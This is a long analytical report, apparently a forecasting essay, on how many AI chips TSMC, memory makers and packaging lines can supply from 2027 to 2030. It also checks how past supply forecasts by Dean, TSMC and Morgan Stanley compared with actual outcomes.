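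Memory makers also have little reason to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM unless AI companies pay more, because ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it earns about as much. AI servers need a lot of ordinary DRAM too, which limits how much production can move to HBM. Each of Nvidia's new server processors comes with three times as much ordinary DRAM as the previous one.

Forecasts from within SemiAnalysis differ on how much memory consumers will give up. Chiam and colleagues' base case was a fall of 10–15%. In the same month, Patel said phone sales might drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, a fall of 27%, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Phones are only part of the consumer market, but these forecasts imply quite different amounts of spare memory.

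### What TSMC could offer Google

Google's attempt to buy more wafers in 2025 suggests roughly when a year's supply becomes fixed. Early in the third quarter, Google raised its planned TPU production several times within six weeks, so suddenly that it had to explain the increase to TSMC. Much of the extra production was for Anthropic. According to Patel, Anthropic's compute team saw the shortage coming before Google did.

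Then demand for Google's own AI products took off, and its executives went back to TSMC to ask for more. According to Patel, TSMC replied that it had sold out and could perhaps find another 5–10% for 2026, but that they should really be discussing 2027.

Patel inferred this from supply data and says he doesn't know exactly what happened. If he is right, Google could still get significantly more supply in mid-2025, but by the end of the year it could barely add to its supply for 2026. TSMC's wafers for each year were almost fully allocated before the year began. Chips reach data centres about seven months after TSMC makes the dies, so the 2026 allocation, settled in December 2025, largely determined the chips that would enter service until mid-2027.

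The 5–10% was an offer to one customer, and total supply may have been even less flexible, since TSMC could have found those wafers by giving another customer fewer. Allocations keep moving between customers, and Chen reports that Amazon's chip unit won more N3 capacity in 2026. These shifts matter a great deal when forecasting what one AI company will have, though they hardly affect a forecast of total supply.

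The story also shows that Google wasn't short of buildings. Patel says it installed large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs made to fill its data centres.

### From wafers to compute

The number of working chips per wafer depends on yield, the share of dies that work. Epoch AI puts yield on advanced processes at 50–85%, with large dies at the lower end. Raising yield from 60% to 75% gives a quarter more chips from the same wafers. TSMC and its customers know these yields, but outsiders have to guess them.

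TSMC can also make more wafers with the same EUV tools by simplifying the process. In an older article, SemiAnalysis expected the first version of N3 to need 30 to 35 EUV passes per wafer, so that ten tools could make about 15,000 wafers a month. The versions that TSMC's customers now use need about 20 passes, so ten tools running at the same speed could make roughly 24,000 a month.

New chips are the largest source of both growth and forecast error. Suppose a new chip provides twice as much compute per wafer as the old one and replaces it halfway through the year. Average output over the year is then 1.5 times the old level. If the launch slips by three months, the average falls to 1.25 times the old level, which is 17% less than planned. A six-month slip reduces it by a third. Such slips are common. N3 started three to four months late compared with N5, and SemiAnalysis estimated that wafer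 shipments were about six months behind.

A late chip can reduce compute supply by more than this calculation suggests if its predecessor uses a different process. If Rubin is late, for example, TSMC can't use its N3 lines to make more Blackwells. It would have to give the wafers to Google or Amazon, which could use them only if they had enough memory and packaging.

Finished chips don't always become usable compute either. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, equal to about 5% of all the AI compute that designers had delivered by then. Patel says technicians need to remove around 15% of newly deployed Blackwells, though some of them work once plugged back in.

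Gigawatts can also be a poor measure of compute. Today's AI chips use about one watt per square millimetre of silicon. Patel says designers could double this with better cooling, but might get only 20% more performance. Each gigawatt would then need half as many wafers. The same N3 output would fill twice as many gigawatts of data centres as a forecaster assuming one watt had expected, but do only 1.2 times as much computing.

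Capacity therefore converts into compute at a roughly known rate for chips already in production, but two or three years out, the rate depends on chips that nobody has tested in volume.

### An illustrative forecast for 2027 to 2030

The forecast below is illustrative and combines the published figures with assumptions that a specialist with private data could improve. It gives the IT power, in gigawatts, of the AI chips that data centres switch on each calendar year, and assumes that demand keeps exceeding supply.

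For 2027, the relevant wafers are those TSMC makes between June 2026 and May 2027. If N3 output rises steadily from 150,000 wafers a month in June to 180,000 in October and then stays level, the total is about 2.1 million. Applying AI's 60% share to the 2026 months and 86% to the 2027 months gives 1.5 million wafers, enough for 27 gigawatts of Rubin-like chips. Blackwell and other chips on older processes might add another 5 gigawatts, for a total of 32.

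On these assumptions, TSMC had made nearly half of those wafers by the start of December 2026, and December's were already on its lines. The wafers that can still be reassigned are mainly those from January to May. Switching a quarter of the non-AI wafers from those months to AI would add 0.6 gigawatts, or 2%, and switching all of them would add 7%.

The 2028 forecast assumes that new fabs raise N3 output to an average of 200,000 wafers a month. AI's 86% share of that output would support about 38 gigawatts. TrendForce expects N2 to approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and capacity to grow 70% a year until 2028. If AI gets a fifth of N2, and a gigawatt needs as many N2 wafers as N3 wafers, N2 adds 7 gigawatts, for a total of 45. Memory may run out first. Patel expects few new memory fabs to be ready for tools before late 2027 or 2028. Memory makers don't publish enough to support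 a separate estimate, so the forecast assumes that HBM supply roughly keeps pace and allows a wider margin of error.

The 2029 figure of about 66 gigawatts assumes 230,000 N3 wafers a month and AI taking 40% of N2. The 2030 figure starts from the EUV ceiling, which is about 165 gigawatts after allowing for start-up time and the delay before chips enter service. If AI gets a little over half of the EUV passes, its share is about 90 gigawatts.

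| Year switched on | Likely binding constraint | Room to stretch | Central estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | N3 wafers, with data centres close behind | 2–7%, from non-AI N3 wafers | 32 GW | 27–38 GW |
| 2028 | HBM or N3 wafers | About 10%, from phone wafers on N3 and N2 | 45 GW | 35–58 GW |
| 2029 | Cleanroom space, then EUV tools | About 25%, from phone wafers and converted lines | 66 GW | 45–96 GW |
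| 2030 | EUV tools, possibly power | Up to about 80%, if AI took every EUV pass | 90 GW | 51–160 GW |

The 2028 stretch assumes that AI gets a quarter of the remaining N3 wafers and a tenth of the remaining N2 wafers. The 2029 figure assumes a quarter of each, plus another round of conversions as large as the one in 2026.

The ranges come from separate guesses about each source of error. A factor of 1.10 means the forecaster expects to be within about 10% four times out of five. If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

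| Source of error | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the binding input | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.60 |
| AI's share of it | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Late data centres | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| **Combined error in gigawatts** | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.46 | 1.78 |
| Conversion into H100-equivalents | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| **Combined error in H100-equivalents** | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.95 |

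Some of the figures for 2027 have a basis in evidence. Outside estimates differ even for current N3 output. TechNode (2026) reports 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month for the second quarter, 7–17% more than TrendForce's figure for the first half. The allowance for late data centres matches the 12% shortfall that would result if a third of sites opened six months late.

The later figures are mostly judgement. They grow because companies haven't yet made many of the decisions that will determine output in 2029 and 2030, and those decisions can change quickly. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Expansion Fails to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports that TSMC's estimate of the equipment it needs nearly doubled within two quarters. The site gets Wei's job title wrong, so it isn't a reliable source, but ASML's changes of plan also suggest that such decisions can change quickly.

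### Reading off the horizon

The forecast of new compute in H100-equivalents stays within an allowed error of 1.25 for 2027 but not for 2028. Interpolating between the two years gives a horizon of about 1.2 years. With an allowed error of 1.5, the horizon is about 2.6 years.

| What the forecast measures | Horizon at 1.25 | Horizon at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New compute in a year, in H100-equivalents | 1.2 years | 2.6 years |
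| New chips in a year, in gigawatts | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |
| Total stock, in H100-equivalents | 1.9 years | 3.2 years |

The stock figures assume that the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, that today's stock is known and that each year's error goes in the same direction. Today's stock is also uncertain, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

The horizon at 1.25 is hard to extend. If forecasters knew the output of fabs and memory plants in 2028 as well as they know it for 2027, the error for that year would fall only from 1.36 to 1.31. If they instead knew exactly how many H100-equivalents each gigawatt would provide, it would fall to 1.28. They would need both improvements to extend the horizon to two years.

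The horizon could easily be shorter, because the calculation treats the errors as independent. A fall in demand could cut orders, delay buildings and postpone new chips all at once. If every error for 2027 went the same way, the combined factor would be 1.10 × 1.07 × 1.12 × 1.12, or about 1.48. The forecast would then fail the 1.25 standard within the first year and only just meet the looser one.

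Under the argument for predictability, the horizon is about the lead time of the binding constraint, which is two and a half years or more for logic capacity that needs a new building. The forecast supports that conclusion if an error of 1.5 is acceptable. If the acceptable error is 1.25, supply is predictable for only about half as long.

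## How past forecasts of AI chip supply turned out

The horizon of about 1.2 years for new compute depends on error ranges that are mostly guesses, so past forecasting errors are a useful check on them. Few public forecasts give both a physical quantity and a date. The most useful is Dean's from April 2025, because he gave yearly figures for chip production and the world stock and explained how he reached them. The ratios below are the outcome divided by the forecast, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

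### Counting the chips sold in 2025

The quarterly sales figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026 add up to 1.3 million H100 equivalents in 2023, 5.3 million in 2024 and 9.7 million in the first nine months of 2025. Its data for the last quarter of 2025 were incomplete, but Voronoi's chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which apparently uses a later version of the same data, shows 4.5 million for that quarter. That makes 14.2 million for 2025 and 21 million since the start of 2022.

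These totals need a small correction before anyone can compare them with Dean's. He counted only chips with at least a quarter of an H100's performance, while Epoch AI also counts weaker ones such as Google's TPU v5e, Amazon's first Trainium and Nvidia's H20. Excluding those three removes 0.9 million H100e, most of it from before 2025. Dean also multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, but Epoch AI finds that this rarely changes how chips compare. Epoch AI leaves out the smaller chip designers, which lowers its totals.

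By Dean's definition, the stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e, 1.12 times the 18 million he had forecast. Production in 2025 was about 14.1 million H100e, 1.28 times his forecast of 11 million.

Dean's 18 million is most fairly compared with chips delivered, because he started from chips produced. Other counts make it look too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of "more than 15 million". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. As a forecast of running compute, 18 million would therefore have been too high by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5.

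The outcomes are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about 15% either way for Nvidia's main chips, and they are wider for most other designers. A ratio of 1.12 between forecast and outcome could therefore come entirely from uncertainty about the outcome, but a ratio of 1.28 probably reflects a real forecasting error.

### Where the errors came from

Dean's forecast of the stock at the end of 2025 was only 2.2 million H100e too low, partly because two errors offset each other. He estimated the stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million, 2.4 million more than the roughly 6.1 million that Epoch AI's data give on his definition. He then underestimated growth in 2025 by 4.6 million, expecting 9.5 million when the stock grew by 14.1 million.

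He put the stock at 10 million in March 2025, so he was forecasting another 8 million by December. Chip designers sold about 11.4 million in those nine months, 1.43 times his forecast. That is a much worse result than the headline figure, and arguably a fairer test, because it excludes the months that had already passed by April.

Outsiders' estimates in 2024 of how much AI compute already existed were poor. Dean compared his figures for the start of 2024 with those in Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI training could keep scaling until 2030. That study estimated that Meta and Microsoft each had 150,000 to 600,000 H100e, and that Google and Amazon each had 400,000 to 1.4 million. Together, the four ranges add up to between 1.1 million and 4 million. Epoch AI's later data show worldwide sales of about 1.6 million in 2022 and 2023, though they leave out older chips and Amazon's own. The study's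 projections for 2030 can't be tested for years.

Dean's forecast for 2025 production was too low mainly because he underestimated the number of chips. His performance estimate was about right. He expected the average chip made that year to do 1.22 times as much as an H100 for the same area of silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up over half of the compute sold in the first nine months, do roughly 1.26 times as much, since each counts as about 2.5 H100e and has about twice the silicon of an H100. Dividing 14.1 million H100e by 1.22 suggests that the industry made the equivalent of 11.6 million H100-sized chips, compared with his forecast of 9 million.

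His forecast was too low because he was cautious about packaging and memory. He expected both to double each year, then reduced the growth to about 1.65 times a year because he thought newer chips would be harder to make. Without that reduction, his method would have given about 13.4 million H100e for 2025, within about 5% of the outcome.

Dean's forecast of electricity use missed by more. He expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The chips delivered by September have a combined maximum draw of about 11 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. That gives about 22 gigawatts, before counting the last quarter's deliveries. Someone who knew the true number of gigawatts and used Dean's ratio to convert it to compute would have overestimated compute by about 60%.

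### Packaging forecasts from 2025 and 2026

TSMC's own expectations for CoWoS capacity can be compared with an outsider's. Dean wrote that TSMC had announced plans to expand capacity 1.6-fold a year through 2026, but he expected it to double each year. He also cited reports that capacity had grown 2.5-fold in 2024, and extrapolating that growth gives a third forecast.

The table applies each growth rate to 37,500 wafers a month, the middle of the industry reports for the end of 2024.

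| Year-end | TSMC's plan as of April 2025 | Dean, April 2025 | Continuing 2024's growth | Forecasts made in 2026 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 60,000 | 75,000 | 94,000 | | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 96,000 | 150,000 | 234,000 | 130,000 | |
| 2027 | | 300,000 | | At least 200,000 | |
| 2028 | | | | 260,000 | |

Capacity in 2025 was 17% above TSMC's plan, taking the middle of the later reports. If it reaches the 130,000 wafers now expected for the end of 2026, it will be 35% above the plan for that date. Dean's forecast of a doubling was slightly too high for 2025 and looks about 15% too high for 2026. The later reports are industry estimates, and their range is wide enough that his 75,000 for 2025 could have been exactly right.

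The forecasts for the next two years have weaker support. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reported the 200,000-wafer figure from market talk in July, when TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among equipment makers. Equipment lead times were at least seven to nine months, so tools ordered in October 2026 would arrive between May and July 2027 at the earliest. That still left TSMC time to reach 200,000 during 2027.

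The figures for 2026 and 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report. They imply that capacity will grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year, slower than TSMC planned in early 2025. If TSMC beats this forecast by as much as it seems to be beating its earlier two-year plan, it will have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. TSMC may not want that much capacity unless supplies of N3 wafers and HBM keep pace.

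### A wrong constraint and a low total

Dean said that wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production for three years, but N3 wafers ran short within one year. His reasoning was better than the failed forecast suggests. He estimated that AI chips had used at most 3% of N5 and N3 output in 2023, so even if production doubled every year, they would need only about 40% by 2027. The same doubling gives 12% for 2025, in line with Epoch AI's estimates of 10% to 12% for that year.

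The arithmetic was right for N5 and N3 together, but the chip designers all moved to N3 at about the same time instead of spreading their orders across the two. Dean's estimate of chip performance included the gain from N3, so he knew that Nvidia would probably use it for Rubin. He could have found the problem by calculating N3 separately. He did foresee the wafer constraint but expected it too late, predicting that it would slow growth from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25 after 2027.

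He did better on packaging and HBM, which were the main bottlenecks in 2025, as he had expected.

Dean's forecast got the total about right even though it got the constraint wrong, partly because most AI chips sold in 2025 used the N5 family, so a shortage of N3 could hardly affect that year's total. Missing a constraint should make a forecast too high, but Dean's was too low for another reason. If N3 wafers limit production in 2027, the two errors may cancel, and his figure of 100 million H100e for the end of that year could turn out accurate even though he was wrong about how the industry would reach it.

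A forecaster who believed Dean about wafers would have raised their compute forecast for a new packaging plant and left it unchanged for an N3 delay. By 2026, updating this way would have been a mistake, however accurate the forecast's total was.

### Individual companies and chips

Dean also forecast how many chips the largest buyers would get in 2025. Adding these forecasts to his estimates of how many they had at the end of 2024 gives expected totals for the end of 2025, which can be compared with Epoch AI's estimates.

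| Company | Expected by Dean for the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's later estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million H100e | About 5 million | 1.25 |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 0.85 |
| xAI | 1.5 million | 0.6–0.7 million | 0.40–0.47 |

The estimate for xAI was more than double the actual figure. Dean had treated xAI's announced plan to spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025 as a commitment. The actual figure covers what xAI used rather than what it owned, but its two large Memphis data centres held only about 550,000 H100e. The error hardly affected the world total, presumably because other companies bought the chips.

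A forecast for a single chip can be hard to check. In early 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon got about 2 million, which would be about 1.6 times the midpoint of the forecast. The estimate is based on two data centres that were thought to hold about 1.3 million of the chips by January 2026, probably around half of all the Trainium2 chips in use.

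That last step is a guess, and Epoch AI may since have lowered its estimate. Voronoi's figure for Amazon in the last quarter of 2025 is 43% below the one Epoch AI published in January. If the rest of the year needs the same correction, Amazon got about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips, and Morgan Stanley was right. Specialists pay for information like packaging allocations, but we can't tell from public data whether it led to an accurate estimate here.

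### How 2026 is going

There is no full count for 2026 yet, but data through the middle of the year narrow the estimate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. The stock in mid-2025 was about 12.7 million H100e, before the adjustment for Dean's definition, so it reached about 33 million a year later. This implies that designers delivered about 12 million H100e in the first half of 2026.

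If they deliver as many in the second half as in the first, production for the year will be 24 million. That is probably too low, because Google's partner Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. If 2026 production is 2.5 times that of 2025, it will be about 35 million. Dean forecast 25 million, which is either about right or too low by a factor of up to 1.4. On his definition, the stock at the end of the year will be 44 to 55 million, compared with his forecast of 40 million.

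In May 2026, Epoch AI made a rough forecast that the stock would grow about as fast as in 2025, when it tripled. A footnote gave a range of two to three times, which would take the stock from 20 million to between 40 and 60 million by the end of the year. The present estimate falls inside this range, but the range is too wide for this to show much forecasting skill.

For Dean's forecast of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 to come true, the industry now has to produce 45 to 56 million H100e in 2027, or 1.3 to 2.3 times as much as in 2026. It would pass 100 million if production kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The 32 gigawatts in the illustrative forecast for 2027 would add 27 to 73 million H100e at the present and projected ratios of H100e to gigawatts for Google's Omaha site, so the stock could end up above or below Dean's figure.

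### The record so far

The table leaves out forecasts for single companies and orders the rest by how far ahead they were made. An asterisk marks an outcome that is still a projection or a plan.

| Forecast made | Date forecast | Months ahead | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Dean | End of 2025 | 9 | World stock | 18 million H100e | 20 million | 1.12 |
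| April 2025, Dean | 2025 | 9 | Production | 11 million H100e | 14.1 million | 1.28 |
| April 2025, Dean | End of 2025 | 9 | AI data centre power | 15 GW | At least 22 GW | 1.5 or more |
| By April 2025, TSMC | End of 2025 | 9 | CoWoS wafers a month | 60,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.08–1.25 |
| April 2025, Dean | End of 2025 | 9 | CoWoS wafers a month | 75,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Early 2025, Morgan Stanley | 2025 | About 11 | Trainium2 chips | 1.1–1.4 million | 1.1–2 million | 0.9–1.6 |
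| April 2025, Dean | 2026 | 21 | Production | 25 million H100e | 24–35 million* | 0.96–1.4 |
| April 2025, Dean | End of 2026 | 21 | World stock | 40 million H100e | 44–55 million* | 1.1–1.4 |
| By April 2025, TSMC | End of 2026 | 21 | CoWoS wafers a month | 96,000 | 130,000* | 1.35 |
| April 2025, Dean | End of 2026 | 21 | CoWoS wafers a month | 150,000 | 130,000* | 0.87 |
| March 2026, Patel | 2027 | 21 | New EUV tools | 80 | 78–91* | 0.97–1.14 |

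Errors seem to grow the further ahead a forecast looks, though not in every case. TSMC's plan was off by a factor of 1.17 after nine months and is heading for 1.35 after 21. Dean's error on the stock is also likely to grow, but his error on production may not. He expected production to grow about 2.3 times in 2026, which could easily prove correct.

Most of the forecasts were too low. That fits the caution of suppliers, who keep telling Patel that his forecasts are too high. Dean started from suppliers' plans and raised them, but not by enough. The clear exception is xAI, where Dean started from a buyer's plans. A forecaster might reasonably adjust suppliers' plans upwards and buyers' announcements downwards, though this is only a suggestion based on a few cases.

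The table's eleven rows represent perhaps four independent forecasts, because seven rows come from one document and two more come from TSMC's plan, which that document drew on. Five of the eleven outcomes are not final. The forecasts also all cover a period when buyers wanted every chip the industry could make. If demand had fallen in 2025, the same forecasts would have been too high, and the record doesn't include a case where demand fell.

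### Would a trend line have done better?

Simply extrapolating the previous year's growth would have predicted 2025 production more accurately than Dean's supply model did. In April 2025, he believed that production had grown from 2 million H100e in 2023 to 5 million in 2024. Multiplying by 2.5 again gives 12.5 million for 2025. His model predicted 11 million, and the outcome was 14.1 million.

With today's better data, the same method gives too high a figure. Nvidia and Google, the only designers Epoch AI counts in both years, sold 3.1 times as much compute in 2024 as in 2023. Applying that growth rate to all five designers gives 16.7 million for 2025. This is too high by a factor of 1.18, still a smaller error than Dean's factor of 1.28.

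The trend line was less accurate for packaging. Extrapolating 2024's growth would have predicted 94,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, a third too many, and 234,000 at the end of 2026, 1.8 times what the industry now expects. TSMC's plan and Dean's forecast of a doubling were both closer.

The estimated growth rate of chip sales has also fallen since the start of 2026, though this may only reflect a change in method. In January, Epoch AI fitted a single growth rate to all its data since 2022 and got 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, it treated the surge of 2023 separately and got 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. Both rates can describe the past correctly, but continuing the January rate from the third quarter of 2025 would have predicted 16.6 million H100e for the first half of 2026, and the actual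 figure was about 12 million.

The interval of 2.7 to 4.1 did not allow for a slowdown. It measures how precisely the data determine the growth rate if that rate is constant, but it was falling. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but says it is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in the company's reported sales in July.

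A trend line will overshoot as long as growth slows, while a model based on suppliers' plans will undershoot if suppliers expand faster than planned. Averaging the two would have worked very well for 2025. The geometric mean of 11 million and 16.7 million is 13.6 million, and the geometric mean of TSMC's 60,000 wafers and the trend's 94,000 is about 75,000. Two cases chosen with hindsight don't show that averaging works in general, but when the two methods disagree, a forecaster has good reason not to trust either one completely.

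### What the record does to the horizon

The illustrative forecast of new compute in the following year is meant to be within a factor of 1.22 four times out of five. Dean's production forecast missed by more than that after nine months, and by a factor of 1.43 counting only the months that were still to come when he made it. By the 1.25 standard, his production forecast had a horizon of less than nine months. His forecast of the stock met the standard for 2025 and may or may not meet it for 2026.

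Forecasters now have Epoch AI's counts, but these would have been of limited help to Dean, whose starting point was already nearly right. He put 2024 production at 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI's figure on his definition is 4.7 million. His error was in growth, which he expected to be 2.2-fold when it was threefold. Better counts improve forecasts of the stock more than forecasts of production.

Growth has been slower since then, and TSMC has already made many of the wafers for 2027, so the next year should be easier to forecast than 2025 was. One failed forecast isn't enough to replace the 1.2-year estimate, but it suggests the true horizon for new compute is more likely to be shorter than longer.

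## Why demand and later supply stay uncertain

That record includes no fall in demand, but the wider chip industry recently had one. TSMC (2024) reported shipping 12.0 million wafers in 2023, 21% fewer than in 2022, because phone and PC makers had too many chips in stock and cut their orders. Lead times limit only how fast supply can rise, so a drop in orders can reduce it without a similar delay.

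### What demand can change within the lead time

Next year's output will be the smaller of the industry's capacity and the amount buyers would take. Suppose capacity is 100 and a forecaster thinks demand is equally likely to be 70, 110 or 150. Output would be 70, 100 or 100, which averages 90 even though average demand is 110. Raising the highest demand figure from 150 to 300 leaves average output at 90, but lowering the smallest from 70 to 40 cuts it to 80.

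A supply forecaster therefore only needs to predict whether demand will stay above capacity. During a severe shortage, that is much easier than predicting how strong demand will be.

Unmet demand mostly raises prices. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices were still rising even for Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old, and that every small cluster they asked about was already taken. Wafer prices are rising too, and TrendForce's *TSMC After Earnings Call* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to raise leading-edge prices by another 5–10% in 2027.

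Strong demand can lead to slightly more supply than planned. TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from close to 30% in January to 44% by October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The new forecast implies about 11% more revenue than the January one. The investment research firm Morningstar attributes the higher forecast partly to older processes and to a faster ramp of expensive N2 wafers, so the increase in AI chips may have been smaller than 11%.

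Weak demand can stop construction as well as leave lines idle. SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Backstabs The DRAM Cartel* reported in late 2022 that TSMC had cancelled its planned 7-nanometre capacity at Fab 22, the Kaohsiung site it later switched to N2. A slump in demand for one kind of chip also doesn't necessarily help buyers of another. According to Taipei Times (2023), Wei said in January 2023 that demand for N3 exceeded what TSMC could supply, while its 7-nanometre lines were emptying.

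### How TSMC's caution led to the shortage of 2026

Supply beyond the lead time depends on what suppliers now believe about demand. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, and was meant for 2028 and 2029. The table applies the same delay to earlier years.

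| Year | TSMC's capital spending | Output it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $30 billion | 2023–2024 |
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | 2024–2025 |
| 2023 | $30.5 billion | 2025–2026 |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 2026–2027 |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 2027–2028 |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion (planned) | 2028–2029 |

TSMC originally planned to spend $40–44 billion in 2022, but in October it cut the budget to about $36 billion. Blanchard and Wu (2022) reported that about half of the reduction came from a weaker outlook and half from late tool deliveries. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks later, but TSMC kept cutting its quarterly spending, from $9.9 billion at the start of 2023 to $5.2 billion at the end.

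If TSMC had kept spending at its 2022 level in 2023 and 2024, it would have spent $12 billion more over those two years, an increase of a fifth. Some of that would probably have gone into N3, the process that ran short in 2026. But it's hard to blame TSMC for not foreseeing the shortage, since as late as April 2025 Dean still thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely.

Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an article from a technology newsletter, argues that the caution was rational. Nearly all of a contract chipmaker's costs are for fabs and tools, which it must pay for even when they are idle. It can lose money for years if it builds too much, whereas building too little only means missing some sales, and cloud companies bear much of the harm from the shortage.

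Wei seems to see it the same way. When an analyst asked in January whether AI demand was real, he replied, "I'm also very nervous about it." He had spent three or four months questioning customers and cloud companies, and had checked their finances and their evidence that AI was helping their businesses. By October, TSMC was sending staff to check on construction and power at American data centres, according to 张. Wei said he did not know whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row.

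Suppliers' plans are therefore partly demand forecasts, made by people who lose more by overestimating demand than by underestimating it. This helps explain why so many of the supply forecasts in the record were too low.

TSMC tends to spend what it says it will. In 2021 it announced a plan to spend $100 billion over three years, and it spent about $97 billion despite the slump. When an analyst asked for a similar three-year figure in July 2026, TSMC declined to give one.

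Stratechery argued in January that only competition would make TSMC invest enough. TSMC has since raised the midpoint of its 2026 budget from $54 billion to $62 billion, which is 52% more than it spent in 2025. In October Wei said that he did not want to leave business to others, and that TSMC was discussing a role in Terafab, Musk's planned chip factory. Competition may have contributed to the budget increase, but stronger demand would explain it just as well.

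### What the 2027 budget says about 2029

Because of the same delay, TSMC's spending in 2027 will mainly affect supply in 2029 and 2030. The company said in October that it was too early to give a figure, so outsiders have to rely on analysts' estimates.

| Estimates made in | Average or typical estimate for 2027 | Individual estimates |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Above $55 billion | |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Bank of America $75 billion |
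| August 2026 | $75 billion | Bank of America $78 billion |
| October 2026 | $75 billion | Goldman Sachs $85 billion, UBS $90 billion |
| November 2026 | About $80 billion | Bank of America $83 billion |

The January figure comes from brokers' forecasts that TrendForce reported, and the May figures come from Investing.com's *Bank of America Raises TSMC Capex Forecast on Chip Demand*. The August source is 謝 (2026), *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元*, and the November source is 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*.

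In October, the highest estimate was 1.2 times the average, but the implied difference in 2029 supply is smaller. If the capacity TSMC adds in 2028 and 2029 is proportional to its spending in 2026 and 2027, UBS's figure implies only 11% more new capacity than the average does ($152 billion of spending against $137 billion). The difference in total output is even smaller, because older fabs keep running.

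The changes in analysts' estimates over time are more worrying. The typical estimate of TSMC's 2027 spending has risen by about 45% since January, when it was lower than what TSMC now plans to spend in 2026. Analysts share most of their information, so they can all be wrong together. Another revision of that size would raise the new capacity for 2028 and 2029 by about 25%.

Capital spending is also an imperfect guide to wafer capacity. TSMC says N2 capacity costs substantially more than the same amount of N3 capacity, and A14 will cost more still. Morgan Stanley estimated that about $3 billion of TSMC's spending could go to higher equipment prices and another $8 billion to prepayments for tools. The prepayments should eventually add capacity, but the higher prices will not.

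TSMC's board approvals are better evidence than analysts' estimates, because the company orders tools only after the board has approved the money. In November the board approved $41 billion, which took the total for 2026 to 116% above the previous year's. Buildings and cleanrooms made up 35% of approvals in the year to August, down from an average of 47% in 2024 and 2025. 謝 points out that a shift from buildings to tools usually means new capacity is getting close to opening.

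TSMC can still slow its expansion. Morningstar suspects that TSMC is keeping the timing of its extra Arizona fabs vague so that it can delay them if AI construction slackens. But in January TSMC expected AI accelerator revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, reaching nine to ten times its 2024 level. The illustrative gigawatt forecast grows more slowly, by about 44% a year from 2027 to 2029, but TSMC's figure includes price increases.

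### Will investors wait for returns?

TSMC's customers also need funding. In a September 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho predicted that longer lead times would slow the growth of compute, and investors' caution is central to their argument.

Nobody knows how much money a cluster a thousand times larger would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to pay for one moderate increase at a time. Larger increases also require types of construction that take longer.

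| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

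Between the top and bottom rows, investment increases 10,000-fold and the lead time increases by four to five years, which gives their estimate of roughly one extra year for each tenfold increase in investment.

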